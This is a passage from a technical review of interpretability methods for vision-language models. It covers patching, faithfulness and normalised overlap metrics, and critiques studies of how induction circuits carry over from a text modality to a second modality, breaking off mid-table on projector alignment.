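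Because the score is an absolute value, a high score shows that a component matters but not whether it helps or hurts. The estimate is also made for one component at a time, so it can miss duplicates, just as a single knockout does.

### What is different about images

Replacing "banana" with "flower" in a text prompt gives a natural counterfactual of the same length, but images have no equally simple substitution. Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every image token, with a standard deviation three times that of the tokens, which reduced accuracy on yes-or-no questions to about 50%. A decoder has probably never processed such vectors in training, so a component may stand out because of how it reacts to unusual input rather than how it processes images.

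In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024), Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues replaced the picture with a natural picture that differs in one property, such as a goat instead of a puppy lying on grass. They compared this method with using noise in two models, BLIP and LLaVA. Patching the MLPs had an effect only in the last layer with noise, but also in early and middle layers with the image pairs. Edited pictures from an image generator gave results similar to those from the natural pairs.

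Golovanevsky and colleagues consider noise unreliable, partly because many studies of text models find that middle layers matter. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since nobody knows independently which layers should matter in these models. Noise destroys everything in the picture, so it can be used to find components that carry any visual information, while a puppy-and-goat pair can be used to find those that distinguish a puppy from a goat. The pair is therefore better for studying a circuit with a specific task. However, two photographs usually also differ in background and lighting, and generated pictures can contain artefacts such as extra fingers.

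Integrated gradients bring back part of the problem even when both pictures are natural, because the points between the pictures' embeddings are mixtures that may not match anything the image encoder would produce.

Positions are also hard to match across modalities because image patches do not line up with words. One banana can cover dozens of patches, and a single patch can contain parts of two objects. Nikankin and colleagues split each prompt into data (the picture or the text that describes it), query (the question) and generation (the last token, where the answer appears). The question is the same in the image and text versions, so they can match its positions. They ignore position in the data part, which makes the comparison possible but loses any information about where in the picture a component acts.

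Where to patch also depends on how the image enters the model. In a model such as LLaVA, a researcher can patch the decoder's ordinary attention. In Llama-3.2-Vision, which Liu and colleagues also tested, the researcher would instead patch the cross-attention layers, which make up 8 of the 40 layers. These layers have no image to attend to when the prompt is text-only, so they count as image-specific by construction in any comparison that includes them. Thube attributes the largest effects in LLaVA-1.5 to cross-attention layers, but that model has no such layers and processes image tokens with self-attention, so the result can at most show the depth at which the effects occur.

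### Faithfulness

Patching scores rank components but do not show how many of them a task needs. To find out, Nikankin and colleagues take the highest-scoring components as a provisional circuit $c$, give every component outside it the activation from a counterfactual prompt, and measure faithfulness:

$$F(c) = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_c - \mathrm{LD}_{\varnothing}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\varnothing}}$$

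Here $\mathrm{LD}_c$ is the logit difference with only the circuit intact, $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}}$ is the logit difference of the full model, and $\mathrm{LD}_{\varnothing}$ is the logit difference with everything ablated. Nikankin and colleagues average this ratio over prompts. If the three values are 3.2, 4 and −1, faithfulness is 4.2 / 5, or 0.84. They enlarge the circuit step by step and keep the smallest one whose faithfulness exceeds 0.8.

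High faithfulness shows that a circuit is nearly sufficient for the task, but not that it is the only such circuit or that it contains every component that normally contributes. If two heads are duplicates, the text circuit may include one and the image circuit the other, and the circuits will look separate although both heads can serve both modalities. A useful control is to extract the text circuit twice from different prompts. If the two versions share only 60% of their components, then 60% is the most overlap to expect between the text and image circuits.

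The ratio can also become unstable. When the full model scores the right answer only slightly above the counterfactual one, the denominator may be close to zero, and one such prompt can distort the average. This is more likely for images, because these models are usually less accurate on them.

### Normalised overlap

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, so Nikankin and colleagues also compute the IoU of two random circuits of the same sizes and rescale the result:

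$$\mathrm{NIoU} = \frac{\mathrm{IoU} - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

Zero now means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means identical circuits. On average, their text circuits contain 7% of the model's components and their image circuits 15%. In an imaginary model with 10,000 components, that would be 700 and 1,500. Two random circuits of these sizes share 700 × 1,500 / 10,000, or 105 components, out of 2,095 in the union, so their IoU is 0.05. If the real circuits share 300, their IoU is 300 / 1,900, or 0.16, and the normalised score is

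$$\frac{0.158 - 0.050}{1 - 0.050} \approx 0.11$$

The 300 shared components make up 43% of the text circuit, even though the normalised score is only 0.11. The score is low partly because the circuits differ in size. Even if the image circuit contained the entire text circuit, the IoU would be only 700 / 1,500, or 0.47, and the normalised score 0.44. The image circuits are larger at least partly because pictures take up more tokens. An image circuit can therefore contain much of the text circuit and still have a low normalised score, so readers need the sizes of both circuits to interpret the score.

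Overlap figures from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers measure overlap differently. Li and colleagues report the share of one top set that appears in another set of equal size. When two equal sets share half of their members, that measure gives 50%, but IoU gives 33%.

Nikankin and colleagues map positions between image and text prompts in both directions and average the two results, because image prompts contain special tokens with no counterpart in the text version. They also calculate IoU separately for heads and neurons before averaging. Otherwise, the score would be determined by the neurons, which are far more numerous. With separate calculations, one shared head affects the score much more than one shared neuron.

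### Swapping part of a circuit

Overlap cannot show whether different components do the same job. Nikankin and colleagues test this by exchanging parts of the two circuits. For the query part, they keep the data and generation parts of the text circuit but replace its query part with that of the image circuit. They then run *text* prompts, ablate everything outside this hybrid circuit, and measure faithfulness. Next they do the reverse with image prompts and average the two:

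$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[F\big(c_L^{D} \cup c_{V \to L}^{Q} \cup c_L^{G},\, T_L\big) + F\big(c_V^{D} \cup c_{L \to V}^{Q} \cup c_V^{G},\, T_V\big)\Big]$$

$L$ and $V$ are the text and image circuits. $D$, $Q$ and $G$ are the data, query and generation parts, and $T_L$ and $T_V$ are the two versions of the task. The arrows mean that the positions have been matched to the other modality.

The swap changes which components stay active, without moving any activations or weights. These components compute their outputs from the new prompt as usual. So if the hybrid circuit works on text, the components that the image circuit uses for the question can also process the question in a text prompt.

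Random replacements again provide the baseline. If the query part contributes little to a task, almost anything could replace it without much loss. Nikankin and colleagues therefore also insert the same number of random components, and rescale faithfulness so that this baseline is 0 and the original circuit is 1. For example, if faithfulness is 0.85 for the original circuit, 0.35 for the random baseline and 0.75 after the swap being tested, the rescaled score is 0.8.

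A successful swap shows that the components can perform the function in the other modality, but not that they normally do. They may be spare copies that matter only when a researcher ablates the components that usually perform it. This distinction matters little for whether text and images share a function, but it matters a lot for whether training built a separate image circuit, because components that work for both modalities are hardly specific to images.

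The table lists what each test can establish if its controls hold.

| Test | Sense of sharing | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking heads on text and image prompts | Components, as candidates only | Chance overlap for the real candidate pool, and repeated rankings |
| Ranking heads in the backbone and the multimodal model | Origin, as candidates only | The same, with prompts of similar length |
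| Knocking out the same heads on text and image prompts | Components | Random heads from the same layers, and an unrelated task |
| Knocking out the same heads in the backbone and the multimodal model | Origin | The same |
| Patching within each modality, exactly or with gradients | Components | Natural image pairs and unrelated donor prompts |
| Patching from a text run into an image run | Representation | An unrelated text donor, and a layer well before the output |
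| Faithfulness | None alone, but it shows that a circuit is good enough to compare | Circuits from separate sets of prompts |
| Normalised IoU | Components | Random circuits of the same sizes, and the highest score that those sizes allow |
| Swapping part of a circuit | Function | Random components of the same number |

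## What a second modality changes in a small trained transformer

Researchers rarely know everything a full-size backbone learned before it was trained on images. If they train a small transformer on artificial data, they can choose every training example and measure the same attention heads before and after adding a second modality. Huang and colleagues took this approach and concluded that training on the first modality (M1) builds the induction circuit and training on the second (M2) refines it. Their results fit this conclusion, but some would look much the same if it were wrong.

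### The testbed

The items in both modalities are random vectors. For each class $k$, Huang and colleagues draw a prototype $\mu_k$ with $D$ dimensions, and each item of that class is a noisy copy:

$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\,\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise of about the same length as the prototype, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much the items of a class differ. The items form clusters around the prototypes, which is called a Gaussian mixture. At the default of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, two items of the same class have a dot product of about 0.99. Two items of different classes have a dot product of about 0, give or take $1/\sqrt{D}$ (0.13 for M1, with 64 dimensions, and 0.18 for M2, with 32). Classes within a modality are therefore easy to tell apart, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the testbed probably understates how hard it is to align real modalities.

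By default, M1 has 8,192 classes and M2 has 256. Each class has a fixed label during training. M1 uses 32 labels and M2 uses 16 of them, just as a multimodal model's answers usually use the vocabulary of its text backbone. A prompt contains eight labelled examples, four from each of two classes.

Because the labels are fixed, a model could memorise them, which is called in-weight learning. Two tests rule this out, one using classes that never appeared in training and the other using familiar classes with their labels swapped in the prompt, so that a memorised answer is wrong. The reported in-context accuracy is the average accuracy on these two tests.

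Huang and colleagues first train a two-layer decoder on pairs of M1 items and labels. They then add a small MLP as the projector for M2 and train it together with the decoder on triplets. The decoder has MLPs and rotary position encoding, as recent language models do, whereas many earlier studies of induction heads used attention-only transformers. Results are averages over five random seeds.

Two different levels of guessing matter for everything that follows. A model that picks at random between the two labels in the prompt scores about 0.5. A model that ignores the prompt and picks one of the 16 labels scores 1/16, or 0.0625. Since an answer that is not in the prompt is always wrong,

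$$\text{accuracy} = \mathrm{CLA} \times p$$

where CLA is the share of answers that are labels from the prompt, and $p$ is the share of *those* answers that are right. A model that copies labels but cannot match items has a $p$ of about 0.5.

### Which measures rise with accuracy

During the second stage, CLA and the first layer's PHStrength (attention to the preceding token) stay roughly at the values they had at the end of the first stage, while the second layer's IndStrength (attention to the correct labels) rises together with accuracy. These curves are the most direct evidence that the second stage mainly improves matching.

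Huang and colleagues also trained models on data with different statistics and correlated each measure with in-context accuracy across the runs. TLA is attention to all labels, both correct and incorrect.

| Measure | Layer | M1 only | M1 and M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHStrength, one token back | 1 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| PHStrength, two tokens back | 1 | not applicable | 0.48 |
| PHStrength, one token back | 2 | −0.10 | −0.02 (probably) |
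| PHStrength, two tokens back | 2 | not applicable | 0.47 |
| IndStrength | 1 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| IndStrength | 2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| TLA | 1 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| TLA | 2 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| CLA | both | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The second layer's one-token PHStrength with two modalities is uncertain because the original table lists the first layer's value twice, as 0.58 and −0.02, and omits the second layer's. The −0.02 is presumably the missing value, since the same measure was also near zero with one modality.

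The largest change is in CLA, which drops from 0.65 to 0.02. This does not mean that copying labels from the prompt stopped mattering. Suppose accuracy rises with some measure $x$ at slope $b$, and other influences add variation with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. If $x$ itself varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma_x$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{b\,\sigma_x}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

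With $b = 1$ and equal standard deviations, $r$ is 0.71. If $x$ is near its maximum in every run and $\sigma_x$ is a tenth as large, $r$ falls to 0.10, even though $x$ affects accuracy as much as before. This happens to CLA during the second stage, when nearly all answers already come from the prompt. The differences in accuracy then come from $p$, which depends on matching.

The same reasoning makes the 0.58 correlation for PHStrength harder to interpret. A measure that is the same in every run cannot correlate with anything, so the previous-token head must differ between runs. Some runs may have started from better M1 decoders, with better heads that carried over unchanged, or the second stage may have improved the head in only some runs. A correlation across runs cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the flat curve within each run is better evidence that the head stays the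 same.

The rise in IndStrength from 0.61 to 0.70 is also small. If the runs were independent, a difference of this size would need about 310 runs in each setting to reach the usual 5% significance level. The fall in PHStrength from 0.72 to 0.58 would need about 130. The changes in CLA and in the second layer's TLA are big enough that a few dozen would be sufficient. Huang, Roth and colleagues say only that the pool of models is large in *Towards understanding multimodal in-context learning*, an earlier workshop version of the study.

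Huang and colleagues interpret the rise in TLA as a by-product of IndStrength, and their figures support this. The two measures correlate at 0.84, partly by construction, since attention to the correct labels counts towards both. With IndStrength held constant, the correlation of TLA with accuracy becomes

$$\frac{0.56 - 0.84 \times 0.70}{\sqrt{(1-0.84^2)(1-0.70^2)}} \approx -0.07$$

So TLA in the second layer says almost nothing about accuracy that IndStrength doesn't already.

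They then trained a random forest, a regression method that averages many decision trees and can capture curved relationships, to predict accuracy from the measures in runs it had not been trained on:

| Measures given to the random forest | $R^2$, M1 only | $R^2$, M1 and M2 |
|---|---|---|
| PHStrength (layer 1) and IndStrength (layer 2) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus TLA in layer 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
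| All measures | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The two parts of the induction circuit predict accuracy about equally well in both stages, as expected if both stages use the same mechanism. However, the runs differ in the number of classes and in how often a class repeats in the prompt, and both settings can affect the attention patterns as well as the accuracy. A random forest trained on these data settings alone would show how well they predict accuracy without the circuit measurements. If it also reaches 0.9, the regression adds little evidence for the circuit.

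The gain from the first layer's TLA suggests that this layer does more than copy the preceding token. With one modality, TLA had a correlation of about 0.6 with CLA. Huang and colleagues suggest that early attention to labels helps the model restrict its answers to those in the prompt.

### One token back or two

In a triplet, the M2 item sits directly before the label and the M1 item sits two places before it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the previous-token head keeps attending one place back, because PHStrength at two places back has "negligible correlation" with accuracy. But their appendix table gives a correlation of 0.48 for the first layer, which is much closer to the 0.58 for one place back than to zero, and just below the 0.5 they call strong. The workshop version reports the same number and describes it as consistently low.

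A correlation of 0.48 doesn't show that the model uses the M1 item either. With absolute position encodings, attention plots show a sharp previous-token pattern and a clear peak at the correct label. The peak remains with rotary encoding, but the attention around it is much more spread out. A head that loosely attends to its neighbourhood would score on both offsets, and runs in which it does so more strongly might have higher accuracy even if only one of the offsets helps.

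These correlations show only that attention one place back tracks accuracy slightly better. An intervention is needed to test whether the M1 item also reaches the label and whether the induction head compares it with anything.

### Removing the heads

Huang and colleagues zeroed the attention of the first-layer head with the highest PHStrength and of the second-layer head with the highest IndStrength. They also replaced all items of one modality with zero vectors. The last column shows what CLA would be if the model could no longer match items and guessed evenly between the two labels whenever it copied from the prompt.

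| Intervention | Accuracy | CLA if $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.970 | not applicable |
| Previous-token head removed | 0.199 | 0.40 |
| Induction head removed | 0.062 | 0.12 |
| M2 items set to zero | 0.336 | 0.67 |
| M1 items set to zero | 0.063 | 0.13 |

(The intact model scored 0.967 in the experiments with zeroed items.)

Removing the induction head lowers accuracy to 1/16. If the removal destroyed only the head's ability to match, accuracy should still be about 0.5, because the model could choose at random between the two labels in the prompt, as Singh and colleagues' models did early in training. But the model no longer limits its answers to those two labels, so the removal destroys copying as well as matching.

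How much this reveals depends on the number of heads in each layer, which Huang and colleagues do not report. The standard model may well have only one per layer, since they define a single attention matrix for each layer and the scaling experiments in the workshop version start from one head. But they also describe choosing the head with the highest score, which would be unnecessary if there were no others.

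If the second layer has only one head, the result is almost guaranteed. Without attention in that layer, the last position has only its own item and whatever the first layer brought there, which in this circuit is mainly the M1 query, so it has no label to copy. Any solution that collects the label in the second layer would fail in the same way, including a completely new one that developed during the second stage. There would also be no other head in the layer to remove as a control.

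If there are several heads, the knockout is much more informative, but the size of the drop is surprising. Singh and colleagues trained models with eight heads in the second layer, and removing the strongest one barely reduced performance. When they trained models with only one of those heads active, each of the eight could still learn the task, but more slowly. One would expect a collapse to chance after removing one head if the model had only one active head in that layer.

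The 0.199 after removing the previous-token head is harder to explain. It is above chance, so the model still uses some information about the labels, but it is well below 0.5, so removing the head damages more than matching. The first-layer head may also help the model find the labels, as the TLA results suggest. Or the second layer may work badly because its input residual streams are unlike any in training, the usual problem with replacing a head's output by zero.

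Singh and colleagues used a more selective method that could separate these possibilities. They saved the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors from a normal run, then reran the model with those saved values in place and the output of the first-layer heads removed. This keeps the induction circuit intact and removes only the first layer's direct contribution to the answer. In their fully trained models, accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points. If accuracy also stayed nearly the same in the two-modality model, the first layer would matter only through what it supplies to the induction head.

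Evidence beyond ablations would also help. Olsson and colleagues consider the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning to be strong only in small attention-only models, where they could both run ablations and reverse-engineer the mechanism. Huang and colleagues' decoder is small enough to reverse-engineer, but it contains MLPs, and their account rests on attention measures and ablations rather than on analyzing the weights.

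### Removing a modality

Setting the M2 items to zero reduces accuracy from 0.967 to 0.336, which Huang and colleagues take as proof that the induction head depends on M2 to tell examples apart. But a model that loses only this ability should still score about 0.5. As the table above shows, a score of 0.336 could also come from a model that copies a randomly chosen label from the prompt two thirds of the time. The score therefore doesn't mean that M1 alone supports a third of the performance.

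Setting the M1 items to zero has an even stronger effect, reducing accuracy to chance. This conflicts with the idea that the circuit looks only one token back. In such a circuit, the induction head would compare only M2 items, so removing the M1 items should do little harm.

Huang and colleagues explain the collapse by arguing that the circuit's logic remains anchored in M1's embedding space. That would explain why M2 needs a good projector, but not why the model fails on M2 items when the M1 items are removed from the prompt. The projector maps M2 items into M1's space whether or not the prompt contains M1 items.

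The model may use M1 items for matching, for example by having each label attend to both of its items. Losing either modality would then weaken the match, which fits the 0.48 for the two-token offset. But a weaker match alone doesn't explain a score of 1/16.

The zero vectors themselves may cause the rest. Real items have a length of about 1, so the decoder never receives a zero vector in training. RMSNorm rescales vectors to a standard length before each attention layer, but a zero vector stays zero. Without bias terms, its query and key are also zero. Its attention score from every other position is therefore exactly 0, whatever an ordinary item would have scored there, and it attends equally to everything before it. When M2 is zeroed, this happens at the last position, where the model has to answer. If the zeros enter before the projector, its bias terms may turn them into a constant vector,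 which the decoder also never receives in training.

A fairer test would keep ordinary vectors and remove only the information, for instance by replacing every M1 item with a random item from an unrelated class. Making the modalities disagree would reveal more. For example, the query could be the word "ball" followed by a picture of a key, in a prompt that contains labelled examples of balls and keys. If the model answers with the label for keys, it matches on the pictures, and if it answers with the label for balls, it matches on the words. Recording CLA at the same time would show whether the model still copies from the prompt.

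### Inherited, refined or new

The previous-token head is best described as inherited. Its attention pattern is in place when the second stage begins and stays about the same while accuracy rises. But PHStrength does not measure what the head copies, which may have to change because the head now copies M2 items that it never received in the first stage.

The induction head looks refined, since its attention to the correct labels (IndStrength) rises along with accuracy. However, IndStrength can also rise when the head is inherited unchanged, if the projector learns to give different M2 classes more distinct vectors.

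The workshop version reports results for 512-dimensional M2 vectors, with a pretrained M2 encoder in front of the projector. Training only the projector, with the decoder frozen, gave an accuracy of 0.86, and training the decoder as well gave 1.00. Guessing between the two labels would give 0.5, so the frozen decoder achieved about 72% of the possible improvement. The circuit from the first stage can therefore produce most of that improvement without being changed.

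The remaining 14 points require some change in the decoder. This supports refinement but doesn't show which part of the decoder changed. It could be how the induction head matches or copies, the previous-token head, or the MLPs. Training the decoder may also simply compensate for a projector that is too small.

The 0.86 makes a *new* circuit seem unlikely, but the two-stage experiment could hardly have detected one. If each layer has a single head, that head will score highest in its layer before and after the second stage, even if its role has changed completely. Running the original pairs of M1 items and labels through the finished model would help. High accuracy would mean the model has kept its old circuit or a version that works for both modalities, while a collapse in accuracy would mean the second stage has replaced something.

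### Freezing and clamping

The measurements so far follow the circuit while everything trains at once. Freezing some of the weights during the second stage would show which changes are needed:

| Weights left to train in the second stage | What high accuracy would show |
|---|---|
| Projector only | The decoder's heads can work unchanged |
| Projector and the induction head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ | Better matching in the head is enough |
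| Projector and the induction head's $W_V$ and $W_O$ | Better copying in the head is enough |
| Projector and the whole second layer | The previous-token head can work unchanged |

The 0.86 result already covers part of the first row. Measuring IndStrength in those runs would show how much of its rise comes from the projector. The second row is the closest test of Huang and colleagues' conclusion. If training only these two matrices along with the projector closes most of the gap to 1.00, refinement of label matching is the right description. If the third row closes the gap just as well, the projector can probably handle the matching, and the head needed improvement in something else.

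Clamping experiments like Singh and colleagues' could settle the question of the two offsets. Throughout training on triplets, researchers could fix each label's first-layer attention on the M2 item in one set of models and on the M1 item in another. If the first set learns as fast and as well as unclamped models, looking one token back is enough. If both sets learn more slowly or less well, the normal circuit probably combines the two items.

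All of these runs also need a control, which here is a decoder that receives the same amount of further training on M1 alone.

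## How training order, data and the projector decide what is shared

In Huang and colleagues' two-stage experiments, a decoder that has first learned M1 from 8,192 classes needs only 256 classes of M2 to reach an in-context accuracy of about 0.97. They call this a learning asymmetry, in which M1 installs the circuit and M2 only has to supply items the circuit can tell apart. If so, what the modalities share depends heavily on which one came first. The effects of the data, the training order and the projector show how far this explanation holds.

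### Memorising labels or reading the prompt

The decoder can lower its loss either by memorising the label of every class (in-weight learning, IWL) or by finding the matching example in the prompt (in-context learning, ICL). Four properties of the data affect which it learns.

Increasing the number of classes favours in-context learning. Each new class adds a pair to memorise and makes every other pair rarer, while the induction circuit works the same way for any number of classes.

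Burstiness, $B$, is the number of examples per class in a prompt. A prompt with eight examples has eight classes at $B=1$ and two at $B=4$. Higher burstiness also favours ICL, probably because it makes the circuit easier to discover. An untrained head that averages over the labels gives the right one a weight of 4/8 at $B=4$ but only 1/8 at $B=1$, and Muşat and colleagues show that the circuit forms slowly from a weak starting signal.

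Within-class variation, $\varepsilon$, makes memorisation harder because the decoder has to store a label for many different possible items. Raising $\varepsilon$ from the default of 0.1 to 1 lowers the dot product between two items of the same class from about 0.99 to 0.5. More variation promotes ICL but slows learning, since the induction head has to match items that look less alike.

With class skew $\alpha$, the $k$-th most common class has a frequency proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. With 8,192 classes and $\alpha = 1$, the 100 most common make up about 54% of all draws. With $\alpha = 2$, the top ten make up 94%, so memorising ten labels would answer nearly every training question. Huang and colleagues report in their main text that greater skew shifts the decoder towards in-weights learning (IWL), but in two appendix captions they write that it improves in-context learning (ICL). The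 arithmetic supports the main text. They found the best balance between IWL and ICL at $\alpha = 1$, where memorising the common classes helps but the many rare ones still require the prompt.

All four properties matter in the second stage too, but raising $\varepsilon$ in M2 improves ICL much more than raising it in M1. Huang and colleagues argue that a varied M2 forces the projector to learn a mapping that generalises. This makes sense because at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 256 classes are little more than 256 points in a 32-dimensional space, and a projector could fit these points and still place a new class badly. More variation covers more of the space. When M1 has a skew of $\alpha = 1$, the best balance comes when M2's $\alpha$ is also about 1.

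The published sweeps over the number of classes all hold M1 at 8,192 classes. They show that M2 needs little diversity once the model has trained on a diverse M1, but they don't show how far M1's diversity could fall before 256 classes of M2 stopped being enough.

### Training on both modalities from the start

Huang and colleagues tested whether the asymmetry comes from the training order by training decoders on triplets from the first step, with no M1 stage. They varied the number of classes in each modality from 2,048 to 16,384. Each cell below gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the four M1 class counts.

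| M2 classes | ICL, $B=1$ | ICL, $B=2$ | ICL, $B=4$ | IWL, $B=1$ | IWL, $B=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.25–0.27 | 0.37–0.39 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.65–0.68 |
| 4,096 | 0.25–0.28 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.38–0.46 |
| 8,192 | 0.27–0.29 | 0.35–0.62 | 0.88–0.96 | 0.23–0.24 | 0.08–0.10 |
| 16,384 | 0.26–0.31 | 0.50–0.65 | 0.58–0.89 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.07–0.09 |
| Guessing | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

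The last row is calculated rather than measured. For ICL, the calculation assumes that each class gets one of the 16 labels at random and that the decoder always picks the most frequent label in the prompt. The figure for $B=4$ is slightly above one half because two classes sometimes share a label.

Compared with this baseline, the decoder shows almost no ability to match items in much of the table. At $B=1$ no combination does much better than guessing, and at $B=4$ the decoder succeeds only with 8,192 M2 classes or more. In the two-stage experiments 256 were enough, so training on M1 first reduces the number of M2 classes needed by a factor of at least 16.

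The number of M1 classes barely affects ICL accuracy here. At $B=4$ with 4,096 M2 classes, accuracy is 0.57 with 2,048 M1 classes and 0.56 with 16,384. Doubling the M2 classes to 8,192 raises accuracy to about 0.9 on average. Huang and colleagues call this a reversal of the asymmetry and attribute it to position, because the simplest induction circuit matches on the item next to the label, which is the M2 item.

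But memorisation depends on M2 in the same way, which a preference for one kind of induction circuit does not explain. With 2,048 M2 classes at $B=1$, the decoder memorises nearly all the labels. With 2,048 *M1* classes and 16,384 M2 classes, it could memorise the M1 labels instead, but its IWL accuracy is only 0.10. One likely reason is that the M2 query is in the last position, where the decoder answers, so the decoder can look up the query's label without moving information between tokens. Another is that M2 passes through a trainable projector, which can learn to group items by label. When M2 has few classes, memorising their labels may solve the training task before an induction circuit forms.

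Putting the M2 item first in each triplet would separate the effect of position from that of the projector. Adding a neutral token after the query would then show which aspect of position matters. If M2 diversity still dominated, the likely cause would be that M2 items are next to the labels in the examples, since neither query item would be in the answering position.

Some cells break the trend. With 16,384 M2 classes and 8,192 M1 classes at $B=4$, ICL accuracy is 0.58, while the other three cells in that row are between 0.87 and 0.89. The decoder has not memorised the labels, since its IWL accuracy is 0.09. It may be stuck on the plateau that Singh and colleagues observed, where a model picks a label from the prompt but cannot match items. The 0.58 could also be a misprint for 0.88. At $B=2$ with 8,192 M2 classes, accuracy is 0.62 with the fewest M1 classes and at most 0.37 with more.

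Averaging over five seeds could produce such jumps if the circuit either forms or doesn't in each run. At $B=4$, four runs at 0.97 and one at 0.57 would average 0.89. Five of the seven high cells are between 0.87 and 0.89, and the other two are 0.95 and 0.96, close to the average expected from five successes. This is only an inference from the averages, but results from the individual runs would confirm or refute it. If it is right, M2 diversity mainly changes the probability that the circuit forms.

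The table also shows that memorising labels and matching items do not simply trade off. With 16,384 M2 classes at $B=1$, the decoder does neither. Making memorisation harder favours using the prompt, but the decoder must still learn how to use it. Starting from an M1 circuit removes that second difficulty.

### Models trained on text and images together

These results do not carry over directly to large models trained on several modalities from the start. Every prompt in Huang and colleagues' joint training contains both modalities, but a real training mixture usually includes much plain text, on which an induction circuit can form without images. The models in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, for example, learn from 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion multimodal ones. Text could therefore still serve as M1, even without a separate text stage.

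These models learn to use multimodal examples. Adding three examples to the prompt raises the average score of the largest model (3 billion active parameters) by 2.43 points but barely changes that of the smallest (71 million). The gain grows during training and looks similar for all three proportions of image data. It is largest on spatial reasoning, but the examples sometimes lower the score on reading text in images. These results don't identify a circuit, because examples can help by showing the expected form of the answer, without the model copying a label from any of them.

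Training on images also improved some text-only abilities. On mazes and maps described in words, models trained with images beat those trained on the same amount of text alone, and the gap widened with size. The images must have changed weights that text processing uses, but this result doesn't show whether they changed a circuit that both modalities use for spatial reasoning.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) intervenes on Chameleon, a model trained jointly on text and images, along the direction that separates the average activation at image positions from the average at text positions. In the larger Chameleon model, this lowered accuracy by 33.6 points on a text navigation task but by only 0.4 points on a Boolean logic task. Intervening along random directions at the final block did not change navigation accuracy. So a direction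 that distinguishes the modalities also matters for one kind of reasoning in text.

Directions computed from images of random pixels had the same selective effect, which weakens the link to vision because the direction cannot depend on what the pictures show. It might encode a difference in position or layout between a grid of image tokens and a sentence. There is also no text-only version of Chameleon to test whether the direction would play the same role without training on images.

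Joint training does not necessarily give the two modalities similar representations. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared Chameleon and Emu3, which learned text and images from scratch, with models built from text backbones. In Chameleon, the median cosine similarity between image and text tokens stayed below 0.10 at every layer. In Emu3, it fell from about 0.2 to 0. Clustering either model's tokens produced clusters that each contained only one modality.

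In both models, much of the information in a picture reaches the text through a single special token that marks the end of the image. In Chameleon-7B, this token received 40% to 50% of the attention from text to image between layers 2 and 6. Blocking attention to it harmed captioning more than blocking attention to all the image tokens did.

This matters for the induction circuit because, if a label directly follows its picture, the end-of-image token comes just before the label, and a previous-token head could copy a summary of the whole picture from it. In LLaVA-OneVision, which has a text backbone, that token holds much less information about the picture than in Chameleon-7B. Serra and colleagues measured how many of a token's 30 nearest neighbours came from pictures of the same kind of animal. For the end-of-image token, the share rose above 40% in Chameleon-7B but fell below 10% in the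 later layers of LLaVA-OneVision, where the ordinary image tokens stayed above 40%. A text backbone's previous-token head may therefore need help from heads that first gather information from many patches.

Training order may not cause all these differences. The models built from text backbones mostly use image encoders whose features already correspond to text, while Chameleon and Emu3 do not. Image generation is a less likely cause, because Janus and VILA-U also generate images but mix the two modalities in late layers, as LLaVA-OneVision does.

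### When to add the images

Varying when images enter training tests the effect of order more directly. Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025), in *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, took snapshots of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model at different points in its text training. They trained each on another 28 billion tokens, 10% of them from image captions, and then on image instructions. Scores on text and image tasks rose with the amount of earlier text training up to the 80% snapshot. The fully trained model did worse, by about 2% on average across six tasks, but it also had a different learning-rate schedule, so this comparison cannot show that a backbone becomes less able to accept images once its text training is complete.

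Raising the share of captions in the training data improved image scores when the decoder started from the 80% snapshot, except when captions replaced text entirely. When the decoder started from random weights, more captions lowered both image and text scores. This fits the idea that images are easy to learn once a suitable circuit exists. But the 80% snapshot had already been trained on 3.44 trillion text tokens, over 100 times the other decoder's total of 28 billion. Because that total was fixed, each added caption also displaced text, and a model that has learned little language cannot answer questions about pictures.

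Liew and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same total of text and caption tokens and changing only their order. Training on captions last lowered the caption loss by 0.159 nats in a 300-million-parameter model, but by only 0.095 nats in a one-billion-parameter model. It also nearly doubled the text loss, because the final stage contained no text. The lower caption loss did not consistently improve scores on image questions. The rise that Keh and colleagues saw up to 80% is thus at least partly a benefit of more text. Neither study measured attention heads or tested the use of examples in the prompt, so we still don't know whether the order changes which circuits the modalities share.

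### The projector and the encoder

When M1 comes first, the model has to map M2 inputs into a circuit that developed without them. This is harder when M2 vectors have more dimensions. Huang and colleagues found that, with only a projector in front of the decoder, ICL accuracy fell as they increased the M2 dimension. Adding an encoder pretrained to classify M2 items raised accuracy again, and helped more than adding the same number of parameters to the projector.

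They attribute this to alignment with M1, which they measured in two ways. The first, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities within one set of vectors with the pattern within another, and equals 1 when the patterns are the same. The second is the ordinary distance between projected M2 items and M1 class prototypes.

| Measure | 32 M2 dimensions | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
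| CKA, projector only | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| CKA, with encoder | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
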